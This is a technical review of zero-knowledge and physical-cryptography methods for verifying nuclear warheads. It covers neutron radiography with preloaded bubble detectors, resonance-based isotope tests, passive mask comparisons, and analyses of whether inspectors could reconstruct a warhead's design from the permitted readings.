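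This works only if the preload also varies by chance. If the host counted out exactly 400 bubbles each time, the variance of the total would be 600, and an inspector with enough totals could estimate the 600 from their spread. The host must therefore expose the detectors to a fixed dose of neutrons and accept whatever number of bubbles results.

The argument also requires that earlier bubbles don't affect later ones. Philippe and colleagues estimate that a four-minute exposure uses up only about 0.6% of the droplets, so a preloaded detector should be nearly as sensitive as a new one. Temperature is a greater concern because it changes the energy a neutron needs to set off a bubble. If the detectors were warmer during the inspection than during the preload, the totals would no longer equal Nmax.

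### Simulated fakes with preloads

For the new simulations, the group replaced the plutonium pit with the British Test Object, a ball about 19 cm across that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. It contains shells of polystyrene, tungsten (7.75 kg), aluminium, graphite and steel, but no nuclear material.

In 2013, Glaser and colleagues simulated 367 detectors with Nmax at 1,000 and replaced the tungsten with lead of the same dimensions. They compared several statistical tests, each with its threshold set so that 5% of genuine objects would fail. A simple test, which averages the squared differences from Nmax, missed the lead fake less than 1% of the time with data from 60 to 65 detectors, while other tests needed up to 150 to reach the same rate.

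None of these tests uses the detectors' positions, so the host can shuffle the detectors before handing them over. If a genuine object is slightly misaligned, the inspector may then notice a difference but not where it is. Ignoring position makes the tests somewhat less sensitive, because a real diversion tends to affect neighbouring detectors and the tests cannot use that pattern.

Besides the lead fake, the 2014 simulations included a smaller diversion, in which the ball lacked one tenth of its outer tungsten ring (543 g, or 7% of the tungsten). Glaser and Goldston (2015) show the images in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Nmax was 5,000, and the detectors counted only neutrons above 10 MeV, which excludes most of those that have lost energy in collisions. According to Physics World, the technique should reveal both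 kinds of fake even at fairly small neutron doses.

These fakes are easy to detect, however, because lead is much less dense than tungsten and a missing segment leaves a gap. A cheating state would look for the combination of materials that best imitates the original's shadow. The imitation would have to work from every side, since the inspector can choose the orientation, but the simulations don't show how close it could get.

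### The experiment with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A generator produced about 100 million neutrons per second by fusing deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. The generator was inside a large plastic cylinder with a slot that let out a flat, fan-shaped beam. Seven bubble detectors were in a row behind the object, 110 cm from the source.

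The laboratory test used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel on a 3 × 3 grid in place of a warhead. An inch of steel stops 44% of the neutrons and an inch of aluminium 27%, so each arrangement blocks neutrons in a different pattern. An aluminium hood hid the cubes, as a container would hide a warhead.

They encountered a practical problem with counting. They photographed each tube and counted the bubbles with software, but bubbles hide one another in a photograph. If b is the true number, the number visible is about

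B (1 − e^(−b/B))

where B is the most that can ever be visible. They measured this curve with nothing in the beam and used it to correct their counts. To keep the correction small, they limited each exposure to about 120 bubbles.

*Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015) reports a first run with Nmax = 154. That was enough to detect three fakes, but the researchers had to average five inspections to detect a fourth. For the 2016 paper, they repeated every measurement ten times and added up the bubble counts, which gave an effective Nmax of 1,191.

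To prepare the preloads, they took ten radiographs of the reference item and calculated the remaining dose for each detector. They then inspected an identical arrangement and four fakes, always with preloads made for the reference item.

The detectors were not equally sensitive. Their efficiencies varied by 3.7%, so Philippe and colleagues had to calibrate them, and this added noise of its own. Writing Nref for the count that the reference item gives at a detector, they add up four contributions to the variance:

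- Nmax from the calibration
- Nref from the radiograph of the reference item
- Nmax − Nref from the preload
- Nref from the exposure behind a matching item

The total variance is 2Nmax + Nref. At each detector, they divided the squared difference from Nmax by this variance, then added the seven results to get a number T. For a genuine item, T should be about 7. P is the probability that a genuine item would, by chance, give a T at least as large as the one they found.

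| Inspected item | T | P |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference item | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453.35 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The identical item gave an ordinary result. Three of the fakes were unmistakable, including the mirror image, which contains the same materials as the original and would pass any test of weight or composition. The counts also agreed well with MCNP simulations of the experiment, which makes the group's other simulations more credible, at least for 14 MeV neutrons passing through ordinary metals.

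### What the weak result means

The fake with one aluminium cube is harder to judge. A genuine item would produce a result this extreme about once in 77 inspections. The inspector would have caught this fake if the two sides had agreed to reject anything with P below 0.05, but not if the limit had been 0.01. A limit just loose enough to reject it would create a 28% chance of at least one false alarm across 25 genuine objects.

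If 17.88 is a typical value of T for this fake, a test with a limit of 0.01 would miss it about half the time, so β would be about 0.5. The bound for ten objects would then be about 0.55 instead of 0.19. The excess in T grows in proportion to the number of bubbles, so doubling the number would reduce β to roughly one in eight, and quadrupling it would reduce β to well under 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated testing for differences of this size.

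This fake lacked a fair amount of metal, about 650 g, because a two-inch steel cube weighs about 1 kg and an aluminium one about 350 g. In simulation, the group removed a comparable mass, 543 g of tungsten, but assumed four times as many bubbles and many more detectors.

Noise also limits the evidence for zero knowledge. For the identical item, the counts typically differed from Nmax by 51 bubbles, and Philippe and colleagues had expected 54. But 54 bubbles is 4.5% of the total, so a leftover pattern of 1 or 2% would not have shown up. They say a simplification in preparing the preloads caused errors of up to 2%. An inspector could not see such errors in one inspection but might by averaging many.

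The experiment used one orientation, one beam energy and no nuclear material. Nobody presented doctored preloads or assigned preloads at random, so it tested the measurement but not the protocol's safeguard against cheating. Philippe and colleagues describe it as a proof of principle and call for tests with more bubbles, other energies and nuclear materials.

### Later experiments at Princeton

Radiography with 14 MeV neutrons has trouble telling apart isotopes such as uranium-235, which a bomb needs, and the far more common uranium-238. *Two-Color Neutron Detection for Zero-Knowledge Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Yan, 2015) therefore proposed adding a beam of much slower neutrons, around 0.1 MeV. These can split uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which then emit fast neutrons. Detectors that ignore slow neutrons would count only the neutrons from fission.

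The group simulated this for an 8 cm ball of plutonium that was 93.7% plutonium-239, and for a fake that was only 81.2%. The genuine ball would add about 1,540 bubbles to each detector, and Glaser and Goldston hid this number with an Nmax of 10,000. This masking makes the test less sensitive, so the inspector needs more detectors or longer exposures to compensate. The chance variation in a total of 10,000 is 100 bubbles, or 6.5% of the ball's contribution, compared with 39 bubbles if the inspector could count the 1,540 directly.

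The group needed a new neutron source for these experiments. Hepler (2017) presented a design in *Moderated DT Neutron Source for Zero-Knowledge Isotopic Differentiation*, which led to Excalibur, a neutron generator inside a steel cylinder. Jeon, Gilson and colleagues (2025) measured its output in *Characterizing the Experiment for Calibration with Uranium (Excalibur) Neutron Source*. A channel through the steel provides a beam of 14 MeV neutrons for radiographs. When the channel is closed, the neutrons lose energy as they pass through the steel, and 89% of them emerge below 0.8 MeV. Switching between the two configurations takes less than an hour.

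Bubble detectors have worked with both settings. Jeon, Gilson and colleagues (2022), in *Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification*, laid a detector tube sideways behind an object with a sharp edge. The density of bubbles along the tube changed at the edge, which indicates a resolution of a few millimetres. They also confirmed that slow neutrons produced far fewer bubbles than fast ones, which is necessary because bubbles from the source would otherwise obscure those from fission.

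The group's first tests with nuclear material used depleted uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238. *Fissile Isotope Detection as a Complement to Zero Knowledge Neutron Radiography* (Jeon, Gilson and colleagues, 2024) compared it with steel, aluminium, lead and polyethylene under fast and slow neutrons. Uranium gave the strongest signal at the energies typical of fission neutrons, as the group's simulations had predicted. They used an electronic detector beside the beam and no preloads, so they tested the measurement but not yet a zero-knowledge comparison. Telling depleted uranium from enriched is harder, and they planned to try it with blocks enriched to 16%.

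### Replacing the bubbles

Bubble detectors are slow to read, and a detailed image requires very many of them. Jeon, Goldston and Glaser (2021), in *Scintillator Coupled With Photographic Film For Application To Zero-knowledge Verification*, proposed instead using a scintillator, a material that gives off light when radiation hits it, and recording the light on photographic film. When they tried it, the signal was too weak, and in 2025 Jeon and colleagues were planning to replace the film with a sensitive camera.

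*Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification*, by Goldston, Gläser and colleagues, describes the camera version, in which a printed transparency replaces the preload. One neutron beam passes through the object and lights up a scintillator. A second beam from the same source travels unobstructed to another scintillator, which has the transparency behind it, printed with the complement of the expected image. A half-silvered mirror combines the two images, and if the object matches, the camera records a uniform glow. In a simpler version, the complement is printed on the back of a single scintillator and evens out the image directly. *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties* reports a laboratory test of a mask on a scintillator.

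The Poisson argument doesn't apply to printed masks. Suppose one spot on the scintillator receives 1,000 neutrons and another 500, and the mask halves the light from the first so that both look equally bright. The count at the first spot varies by about 32 neutrons between exposures, which the mask reduces to the equivalent of 16, while the count at the second varies by about 22. A camera that took many images could tell the spots apart by their noise, so a design with printed masks needs another way to hide that difference.

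### Comparing two objects without a preload

Marleau (2025), in the final summary report on a device called COGNIZANT, argues that preloads only replace one information barrier with another. The host still puts secret information into the equipment, as bubbles, and the inspector must not look at it. This makes the equipment harder to authenticate. Assigning the detectors at random and testing them later reduces this problem, but the inspector cannot examine a loaded detector before using it.

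Marleau's group at Sandia National Laboratories developed a method that needs no preloading. A single detector between the two objects counts the radiation they emit on their own. A mask rotates around the detector, and wherever one half has an opening, the opposite half is closed.

Suppose an object contributes 500 counts per minute through an opening in the mask and 100 through a closed part. Two identical objects then give a total of 600 at every position of the mask. If the second object is 10% stronger, it contributes 550 or 110, so the total is 610 when the opening faces the first object and 650 when it faces the second. A steady count means that the objects match, to within the resolution of the mask.

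Unlike the cube experiment, one test of this method used plutonium. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Sandia group measured hemispheres of plutonium oxide in identical and different arrangements, and the system distinguished the two cases. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) later demonstrated a complete measurement procedure in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*. They moved radioactive sources in circles, so that over time each looked like a ring. In matching pairs, both rings had a radius of 5, 10 or 15 cm, while in the other pairs one ring was 2 cm larger. The rates of correct results agreed with their models.

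The inspectors may open the device and examine every part, but they don't see the counts. They set upper and lower limits on a simple counter and learn only whether the count has gone outside them. In the Princeton protocol, the inspector can see everything at the end because both sides know Nmax before they start. In this procedure, the steady count would reveal how strongly the objects radiate, so the counter hides it and acts as a very simple information barrier. The agreed limits still give the inspectors a rough idea of the count.

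## Laboratory test: measurements that tell isotopes apart

Neutrons of 14 MeV pass through weapon-grade and reactor-grade plutonium in almost the same way. The counts in preloaded detectors like those of Philippe and colleagues therefore depend on an object's thickness and density, and hardly at all on its isotopes. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, point out that a host could replace the plutonium in a warhead with reactor-grade plutonium, which is easier to obtain.

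In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) use the term "isotopic hoax" for a fake warhead that has the right shape but the wrong material. A geometric hoax contains the right isotopes in a form that would not work as a weapon, such as rough slabs of plutonium instead of precisely made shells.

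In response, the Princeton group proposes adding a beam of slower neutrons, which it has not yet tried in a zero-knowledge comparison. A group at MIT instead looked for reactions that happen only at energies specific to each isotope. It has tried a beam of photons and a beam of slow neutrons.

### Photons that only one isotope absorbs

In nuclear resonance fluorescence, a nucleus absorbs a photon whose energy matches one of its excited states, then gives off the energy as new photons. Uranium-238 has strong resonances at 2.176, 2.209 and 2.245 MeV, and uranium-235 has one at 1.733 MeV. Lead has none below 2.3 MeV. Each resonance is about 1 eV wide. Detectors blur this to about 1 keV, but an isotope's resonances are usually more than 10 keV apart, so they remain distinct. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena (and other adventures in nuclear security)*, Danagoulian compares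 the method to optical spectroscopy, which identifies substances by the colours of light they absorb.

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, based a comparison protocol on this effect.

1. An accelerator fires electrons into a metal target, which gives off photons with a wide range of energies.
2. The photons pass through the reference item. Each isotope in it removes some of the photons at its own resonance energies.
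3. The remaining photons hit an encrypting foil, which contains the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. Those still at the resonance energies make the foil fluoresce.
4. Detectors record the photons from the foil. Thick lead shields prevent them from seeing the warhead directly.
5. The two sides leave the foil in place, put the inspected item where the reference item was, and repeat the measurement.

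The more uranium the object contains, the fewer photons at uranium's energies reach the foil. A spoof with too little uranium therefore produces a stronger uranium signal.

In Danagoulian's version, the host makes the foil, but the two sides agree on which isotopes it contains, and the inspector can confirm from the spectrum that they are present. The inspector supplies the detectors and electronics, which the host checks. Vavrek and colleagues suggest keeping the foil under joint custody, since a host who could change it between the two measurements might be able to make a fake pass.

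The detectors add up all the photons from the foil and form no image, partly because germanium detectors are large and expensive. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) also describes the lack of an image as central to protecting the host's information. To detect geometric spoofs, the inspector repeats the comparison with both objects turned to random angles. The host can provide a new foil for each angle so that the inspector cannot combine the results.

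Kemp and colleagues tested the protocol in simulations, using a model of a Soviet warhead based on measurements made in the Black Sea in 1989. Murphy (2016) reports in *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* that a pair of 21-second measurements exposed a standard set of spoofs more than 99.9% of the time. In Danagoulian's two examples, replacing the weapon-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the strongest line by 107 standard deviations, while replacing it with fuel-grade plutonium, which is much more similar, changed it by 14.6.

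Kemp told Murphy that making a new nuclear weapon would be easier than making an object that could fool the system. Simulating a few standard spoofs cannot establish this, because the claim covers every possible spoof.

### How the foil hides the thickness

Vavrek and colleagues describe the transmission with a simplified formula. They treat the warhead as a flat slab of one isotope with thickness D. If φ₀(E) is the number of photons of energy E in the beam, the number that get through is

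φₜ(E) = φ₀(E) exp(−D [μₙᵣ(E) + μ_NRF(E)])

Here μ_NRF is the resonant absorption, which is large only within about 1 eV of a line. μₙᵣ covers all other interactions and changes slowly with energy.

The signal from a foil of thickness X is proportional to

φₜ(E) μ_NRF(E) (1 − exp(−X μ_eff)) / μ_eff

where μ_eff describes how strongly the foil absorbs photons on their way in and out. The signal thus depends on both D and X, and one number is not enough to determine two unknowns.

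Here is a made-up example. Suppose that both absorption coefficients are 0.1 per millimetre, and that a very thick foil with no object in front of it would give 1,000 counts. The expected count is then

1,000 × e^(−0.1D) × (1 − e^(−0.1X))

If the inspector sees 300 counts, any of the following combinations could be responsible.

| Thickness of the object, D | Thickness of the foil, X |
|---|---|
| 0 mm | 3.6 mm |
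| 5 mm | 6.8 mm |
| 10 mm | 16.9 mm |

However, an inspector who knows the figure of 1,000 does learn an upper limit on D. An object more than 12 mm thick would let through too few photons for 300 counts, whatever the thickness of the foil.

An inspector can compare two objects without knowing X, because the foil changes both counts by the same factor. If the reference item gives 300 counts and the inspected item gives 330, the ratio is 1.1, so the inspected item must be about 1 mm thinner. If the objects match, the ratio is 1 and reveals nothing else about them.

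The formula assumes that every scattered photon is lost, but in a real warhead some scattered photons lose just enough energy to end up at a resonance, where they partly fill the gap that the warhead left in the spectrum. The correction is about 5% for an object with 90 grams of material per square centimetre of beam.

### Uranium plates against lead

Vavrek and colleagues tested the method at MIT with depleted uranium because they had no weapon materials. Their first template was 3.18 mm of uranium between two layers of plastic that stood in for explosive. In the spoof, they replaced the uranium with lead of the same mass per unit area, to within 1%. They also built a second template with twice as much uranium and two spoofs of it, one with lead replacing all of the uranium and one with lead replacing half.

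The encrypting foil consisted of 3.18 mm of depleted uranium and 63.5 mm of aluminium, and three germanium detectors recorded its spectrum. Each measurement took about an hour. The test compared two objects by taking the difference between their total counts in six uranium lines and dividing that difference by its statistical uncertainty.

| Object | Uranium signal (counts per microamp-hour) | Difference from template (standard deviations) |
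|---|---|---|
| First template | 87.9 ± 4.6 | |
| The same object, next day | 99.4 ± 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Lead, first measurement | 140.8 ± 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Lead, second measurement | 153.4 ± 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Second template | 59.0 ± 3.4 | |
| All lead | 109.9 ± 3.4 | 10.7 |
| Half lead | 84.6 ± 4.5 | 4.6 |

With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, the inspector would have accepted the genuine object and rejected every spoof. Vavrek and colleagues suggest a threshold of five if the priority is to avoid false alarms, but the half-lead object would then have passed. The aluminium signal, which should have stayed the same, changed by less than two standard deviations in every comparison.

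The rest of the spectrum supports the objection to ordinary radiographs. Between 1 and 2 MeV, the totals for uranium and lead differed by only 2 to 5% when measured on the same day. Day-to-day changes in the beam caused larger differences, of 6 to 10%.

Those changes were also the main reason the genuine object's signal was 13% higher on the second day. That difference is harmless at 1.7 standard deviations, but a longer measurement would not remove it. With four times as many counts, the statistical uncertainty would halve and the same 13% would be about 3.5 standard deviations, so the inspector would reject a genuine object. The method therefore needs a very steady beam. Vavrek and colleagues calculate that lowering the electron energy by 3% reduces the number of photons at the uranium lines by at least 10%. They expect a modern accelerator to be more stable than MIT's old one.

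Lead is also an easy isotopic spoof to detect because it contains no uranium. The experiment did not include two grades of the same element. It also did not test geometric spoofs, since the objects were flat plates in a single orientation.

### Time, cost and dose for a real warhead

The test objects had 11 to 17 grams of material per square centimetre of beam, while published warhead models have about 50 to 200. The strongest lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are also two to five times weaker than those of uranium-238. Measuring a realistic warhead with the equipment at MIT would take several orders of magnitude longer.

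Vavrek and colleagues therefore propose a dedicated facility with a beam 200 times as strong (5 milliamps) and 30 detectors instead of three, which would cost about $5 million. They calculate how long the facility would need to tell a warhead from a lead spoof by five standard deviations, using a single spectral line. A thick uranium warhead would take 15 to 20 minutes for each orientation. The worst case, a thick plutonium warhead with a uranium outer layer, would take about five hours. By the same formula, a compact plutonium warhead would take less than two minutes.

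These figures count only the time when the detectors are ready to record a photon. In an appendix, Vavrek and colleagues estimate that, for a relatively compact warhead, the stronger beam would overload the detectors about 90% of the time. If the same were true for a thick warhead, the five hours would become more than two days. To reduce the problem, they suggest more detectors, better filters, or future germanium detectors that can handle higher rates.

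The first template received an estimated radiation dose of about 30 grays (joules per kilogram) per hour at MIT. Since the dose is proportional to the beam current, the stronger beam would give the same thin object about 6,000 grays per hour. A real warhead would absorb the energy in more material, so its average dose would be different. Using more detectors allows a shorter measurement, which reduces the dose.

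### Why the photon method is not zero-knowledge

Kemp and colleagues introduced their protocol as a way to validate an object "without revealing either its structure or composition". Vavrek and colleagues, including Danagoulian, who worked on both papers, state that the protocol is not zero-knowledge because the inspector sees the masked data, not just a yes-or-no result.

An inspector can see measurement data without learning about the warhead's design. In the Princeton protocol, the inspector sees every bubble count, but for a genuine object the counts don't depend on the design. The spectrum from an encrypting foil does depend on the design, so a simulator with no information about the warhead could not reproduce it.

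The problem is worse when an isotope has several lines, because each line gives another equation with the same D and X, and the inspector may have enough equations to solve for both. Collins (2018), in *Estimating warhead design properties from multiple resonances in physical cryptographic warhead verification*, simulated such an attack and found that it could give rough estimates of the uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in a warhead.

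As a remedy, Vavrek and colleagues suggest that the host add plates of warhead material, of secret thickness ΔD, in front of the object. The inspector could then estimate only D + ΔD, an upper limit on D, and the foil would no longer have to be secret. They left these plates out of the experiment to keep the beam as strong as possible, so their results show that the comparison can detect lead but don't test this protection.

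### Slow neutrons and a mask

The group's second method uses neutrons with energies of roughly 1 to 200 eV, compared with 14 million eV in the Princeton radiographs. In this range, uranium and plutonium isotopes absorb neutrons strongly at particular energies. An accelerator produces the neutrons in short bursts, and the detector records when each one arrives. If a neutron of mass m takes time t to travel a distance d, its energy is

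E = ½ m (d/t)²

A 50 eV neutron takes 150 microseconds to travel about 15 m, and a 1 eV neutron takes about 1,060 microseconds. The arrival times therefore give a spectrum, with dips at the energies that the object absorbs. Because the dips are directly visible, no fluorescent foil is needed.

Hecla and Danagoulian simulated a version that produces images. It covers only the pit, a hollow plutonium sphere in their model. The host makes a mask that is thick where the neutrons pass through little plutonium and thin where they pass through a lot. If the pit has outer radius r₀ and inner radius r₁, the thickness of the mask at a distance y from the centre is

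d = D − 2(√(r₀² − y²) − √(r₁² − y²))

for y less than r₁, where D now stands for the combined thickness of the pit and mask. From r₁ to r₀, the second square root drops out.

For example, suppose a hypothetical shell has an outer radius of 5 cm and an inner radius of 4 cm, and the shell and mask together must be 8 cm thick along each neutron's path. A neutron through the centre crosses 2 cm of the shell, so the mask must be 6 cm thick there. At 4 cm from the centre, a neutron crosses 6 cm of the shell, so the mask must be 2 cm thick. The mask serves the same purpose as a preload, and the host must keep it just as secret. Hecla and Danagoulian put it in a closed box.

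In simulations with an ideal detector, the image of a genuine pit with its mask was statistically the same as that of a flat plate. A pit of reactor-grade plutonium gave a visibly different image and spectrum, partly because it contains more plutonium-242. Detecting the difference at five standard deviations took only 100,000 neutrons, which a research reactor like MIT's could supply in a fraction of a second.

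The host also hides the isotopes by adding a flat piece of plutonium of another grade to the mask. Suppose the pit and mask together are 5 cm thick and contain 93% plutonium-239, while the extra piece is 2 cm thick and contains 41%. The average is 78%. A pit and mask with 70% and an extra piece with 98% give the same average, and the simulated spectra of the two combinations were indistinguishable. The inspector therefore cannot narrow the pit's grade beyond a range of 70 to 93%.

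Hecla and Danagoulian call this system zero-knowledge. That is true of the grade only if the inspector already knew it was within those limits. The host can widen the limits by using an extra piece that is thicker or contains less plutonium-239.

### A box that fails when it turns

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reports a laboratory test of a simpler version. The test used one detector, without imaging, and replaced the shaped mask with an encrypting filter, a stack of flat metal plates. The inspector doesn't know what is in the filter, which stays in place while the reference item and the inspected item are placed in the beam in turn.

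The group again had no weapon materials, so it used molybdenum in place of plutonium-239 and tungsten in place of plutonium-240. The reference item was a cylinder 50.8 mm across, with 27 mm of molybdenum followed by 3 mm of tungsten, to imitate weapon-grade plutonium. Each measurement took about five minutes at an accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

Two of the spoofs were cylinders the same size as the genuine one but with more tungsten. The third was a box with the same two layers as the genuine cylinder. The table gives the probability that the spectra of two matching objects would differ by chance at least as much as the measured spectra did.

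| Inspected item | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical cylinder | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Cylinder, 50% tungsten | 0.00 | | |
| Cylinder, 90% tungsten | 0.00 | | |
| Box | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The box passes at 0° because both objects are wider than the 44.5 mm beam, so every neutron crosses 27 mm of molybdenum and 3 mm of tungsten in either one. From the side, the neutrons cross the full width of the box, but the curved cylinder is thinner towards its edges.

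The identical cylinder passed at all three angles, although the researchers had taken the objects and filters out and put them back between measurements, and once had to restart the accelerator. They used a different filter for each angle because an inspector might otherwise learn about the shape by comparing spectra across angles.

They chose these angles in advance for convenience. In an inspection, the angles would have to be chosen at random after the host had presented the object, so that a cheat could not design a fake to match them. Even random angles are not always enough, because two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii would give the same signal from every direction if the beam went through their centres. Engel and Danagoulian therefore suggest also shifting the objects sideways by a random amount.

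The researchers used simulations to extend the results to plutonium. In these simulations, a five-minute measurement was enough to detect reactor-grade plutonium or a pit with a radius 2 mm too small. Detecting a difference of 0.1 mm would take about 400 times as many neutrons, because reducing the statistical uncertainty by a factor of 20 requires 20² times as much data. To collect that much data, the researchers propose moving the detector closer, doubling the beam current and measuring for about two hours.

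With a filter containing 1.8 kg of plutonium, the inspector could conclude only that the pit's mass was between 0 and 45 kg. Engel and Danagoulian still say they do not claim a zero-knowledge proof. They aim to protect most of the useful information, but not necessarily all of it. They also have not proved that no mixture of other elements could imitate plutonium's spectrum. Several common metals have resonances close to those of plutonium, though the mixture they considered would add dips of its own.

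### Taking the warhead apart first

Hydrogen in the explosive around the pit scatters slow neutrons. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosive in a Soviet design would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. With present neutron sources, the host would therefore have to remove the pit before the measurement. The photon method can in principle examine a complete warhead, although the measurement would be faster on a partly dismantled one.

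In the procedure that Hecla and Danagoulian describe, the host takes apart the reference item and the inspected item in a closed area, where nobody can bring anything in or out. The host puts each pit in a marked box and all other parts in unmarked boxes. The inspectors then enter and use a Geiger counter to check that the unmarked boxes contain nothing radioactive. This confirms that the pits are in the marked boxes, but only if the host could not swap anything while the inspectors were outside.

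### Two counts instead of a spectrum

The Rensselaer experiment needed a large accelerator. Groups from MIT, Princeton and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have since distinguished isotopes with compact neutron generators. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used one with a flight path of about 2 m to compare highly enriched uranium, a real weapon material, with depleted uranium. Strips of less enriched uranium in front of the target served as the encrypting layer.

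Their device counts neutrons that arrive during two agreed intervals after each burst, instead of recording a spectrum. One interval, from 54 to 58 microseconds, covers a resonance of uranium-235. The other, from 95 to 105 microseconds, contains no resonance of either isotope. Dividing the first count rate by the second prevents a host from passing the test by replacing the uranium-235 with something that absorbs neutrons at all energies.

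The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. Repeated measurements of the enriched uranium agreed with each other. However, the two materials are at opposite extremes of enrichment, so a spoof between them would be harder to detect.

The result also excludes data from a day when the generator's output was unstable. That day's uncorrected ratios averaged 0.389 for enriched and 0.453 for depleted uranium, only about three standard deviations apart. Kowitt and colleagues measured the two intervals one after the other, so a change in the beam between them altered the ratio. Counting both at once would largely solve this problem.

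The device is an information barrier that people can examine part by part. It has no software or microchips. About 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, select and count the pulses, and a row of lights displays the total in binary. Only 15 of the components handle the raw detector signal. The encrypting layer protects the two counts that the inspector sees. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the device with plutonium or with rotated objects.

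Someone could still tamper with the detector or the generator. To guard against this, Kowitt and colleagues adopt a form of cut-and-choose from Engel and Danagoulian, in which the inspectors supply n copies of the equipment and the host takes apart all but two. If the inspectors have rigged two copies, the host will leave both intact with probability 2/(n(n − 1)), or 1/45 for ten copies. But a single rigged copy might be enough to leak the host's data, and the host would leave it intact with probability 2/n, or 1/5 for ten copies.

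## Attempts to recover the secret from the measurements

Even if nobody has tampered with the equipment, an inspector can later try to use the permitted readings to calculate what was in the container. The published attempts use mathematics and simulated data rather than readings from a real warhead.

### One number for a whole object

In MIT's photon method, a single detector adds up everything that gets through the object. The mathematical model for this step is the single-pixel X-ray transform, which Kemp and colleagues introduced along with the method. Let f be the density at each point, meaning how strongly the material there absorbs the rays. A ray that leaves the source at r in direction θ meets a total amount of material

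P(r, θ) = ∫ f(r + tθ) dt

and a fraction e^(−P) of it gets through. The reading is the average of this fraction over the cone C of directions that reach the detector:

K(r) = (1/|C|) ∫ e^(−P(r, θ)) dθ

where the integral runs over C, and |C| is the size of the cone.

A single reading does not even determine how much material is in the beam. An object that lets through half of every ray gives a reading of 0.5, and so does one that lets through 90% on one side and 10% on the other, although the second object has 74% more material in the beam.

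### What a complete set of readings reveals

Readings from every position determine the object. In *Single pixel X-ray Transform and Related Inverse Problems*, Lai, Uhlmann and colleagues (2021) credit Uhlmann with the original proof, which appeared in the paper by Kemp and colleagues, and extend it to curved spaces. They average over all directions instead of over a cone.

Suppose two objects, f and h, give the same reading at every point. At each point, multiply the difference between the readings by the difference between the densities, then add up the results. The sum is zero because the readings are equal. But one can also arrange the same sum line by line, and then each line contributes

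(e^(−P_f) − e^(−P_h)) (P_f − P_h)

This product is never positive, because a line that crosses more material lets less through. It is zero only if both objects have the same amount of material along the line. The whole sum is therefore zero only if the objects match along every line, and the theory behind medical CT scanners shows that objects that match in this way are identical.

The theorem implies that a complete set of readings would identify the design. This helps the inspector, since no fake can match the reference item at every position, but it threatens the host's secret. A protocol therefore has to collect enough readings to expose a fake but too few to reconstruct the genuine object. The proof uses readings at points inside the object, where an inspector could not put a source.

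### Reconstructions from simulated readings

Even if the readings determine the object, noise may make it impossible to calculate the object from them. Lai and colleagues show that the calculation is manageable for objects that absorb little. In that case e^(−P) is close to 1 − P, and the problem becomes ordinary tomography.

They tested this on a standard image of a simplified head, with 101 × 101 pixels and a reading at every pixel. Doubling the noise from 0.5% to 1% doubled the error in the reconstruction. Without added noise, the method also worked when they made the image ten times as dense, but it failed completely at 40 times the original density. A very dense object lets through so little that even rounding errors in the computer can hide the differences between readings.

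Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, use a method meant to cope better with noise and density. Their program looks for the object that minimises

½ Σ (K(r) − measured reading at r)² + α × (total change in density)

The first term penalises disagreement with the data. The second penalises changes in density, so the program favours a few uniform layers with sharp edges, as in public models of a warhead. α sets the balance between the two terms.

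They simulated a uniform ball, a two-layer ball and a three-layer ball. From 1,030 readings with 1% noise, the program recovered the layers of each, with some errors that they attribute partly to the coarse grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells.

The program's task was made much easier by assuming that the object was symmetric around a known centre, so that all cells at the same distance from the centre had the same density. Only about 50 different distances fit inside the ball on this grid, so the 1,030 readings provided about 20 for each unknown density. Without the symmetry, the same number of readings would have to determine roughly 4,000 unknown densities. Turning a perfect sphere doesn't change the reading, so an inspector would also have to vary the distance to the source.

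The balls were also fairly transparent. Even through its centre, the three-layer ball lets through about 41% of the photons. If each gram of material per square centimetre stops about 5% of the photons that reach it, a compact warhead with 50 grams per square centimetre would let through about 8%, and a thick one with 200 grams less than 0.01%.

The readings were also synthetic, used a single photon energy and left out the encrypting foil. The result shows that a single detector does not by itself hide a simple layered object from someone with a thousand unmasked readings. An inspection would provide only a few readings, all masked.

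### Few angles, and a new foil for each

A foil that stays in place for a thousand readings gives little protection, because it adds only one unknown to a thousand equations. If the host changes the foil for every angle, as Engel and Danagoulian did with their filters, each new reading adds a new unknown. Engel and Danagoulian, citing Kemp and colleagues, consider two or three random angles enough to expose a geometric fake. The host could make the filters from one stack of thin plutonium discs by changing the number of discs.

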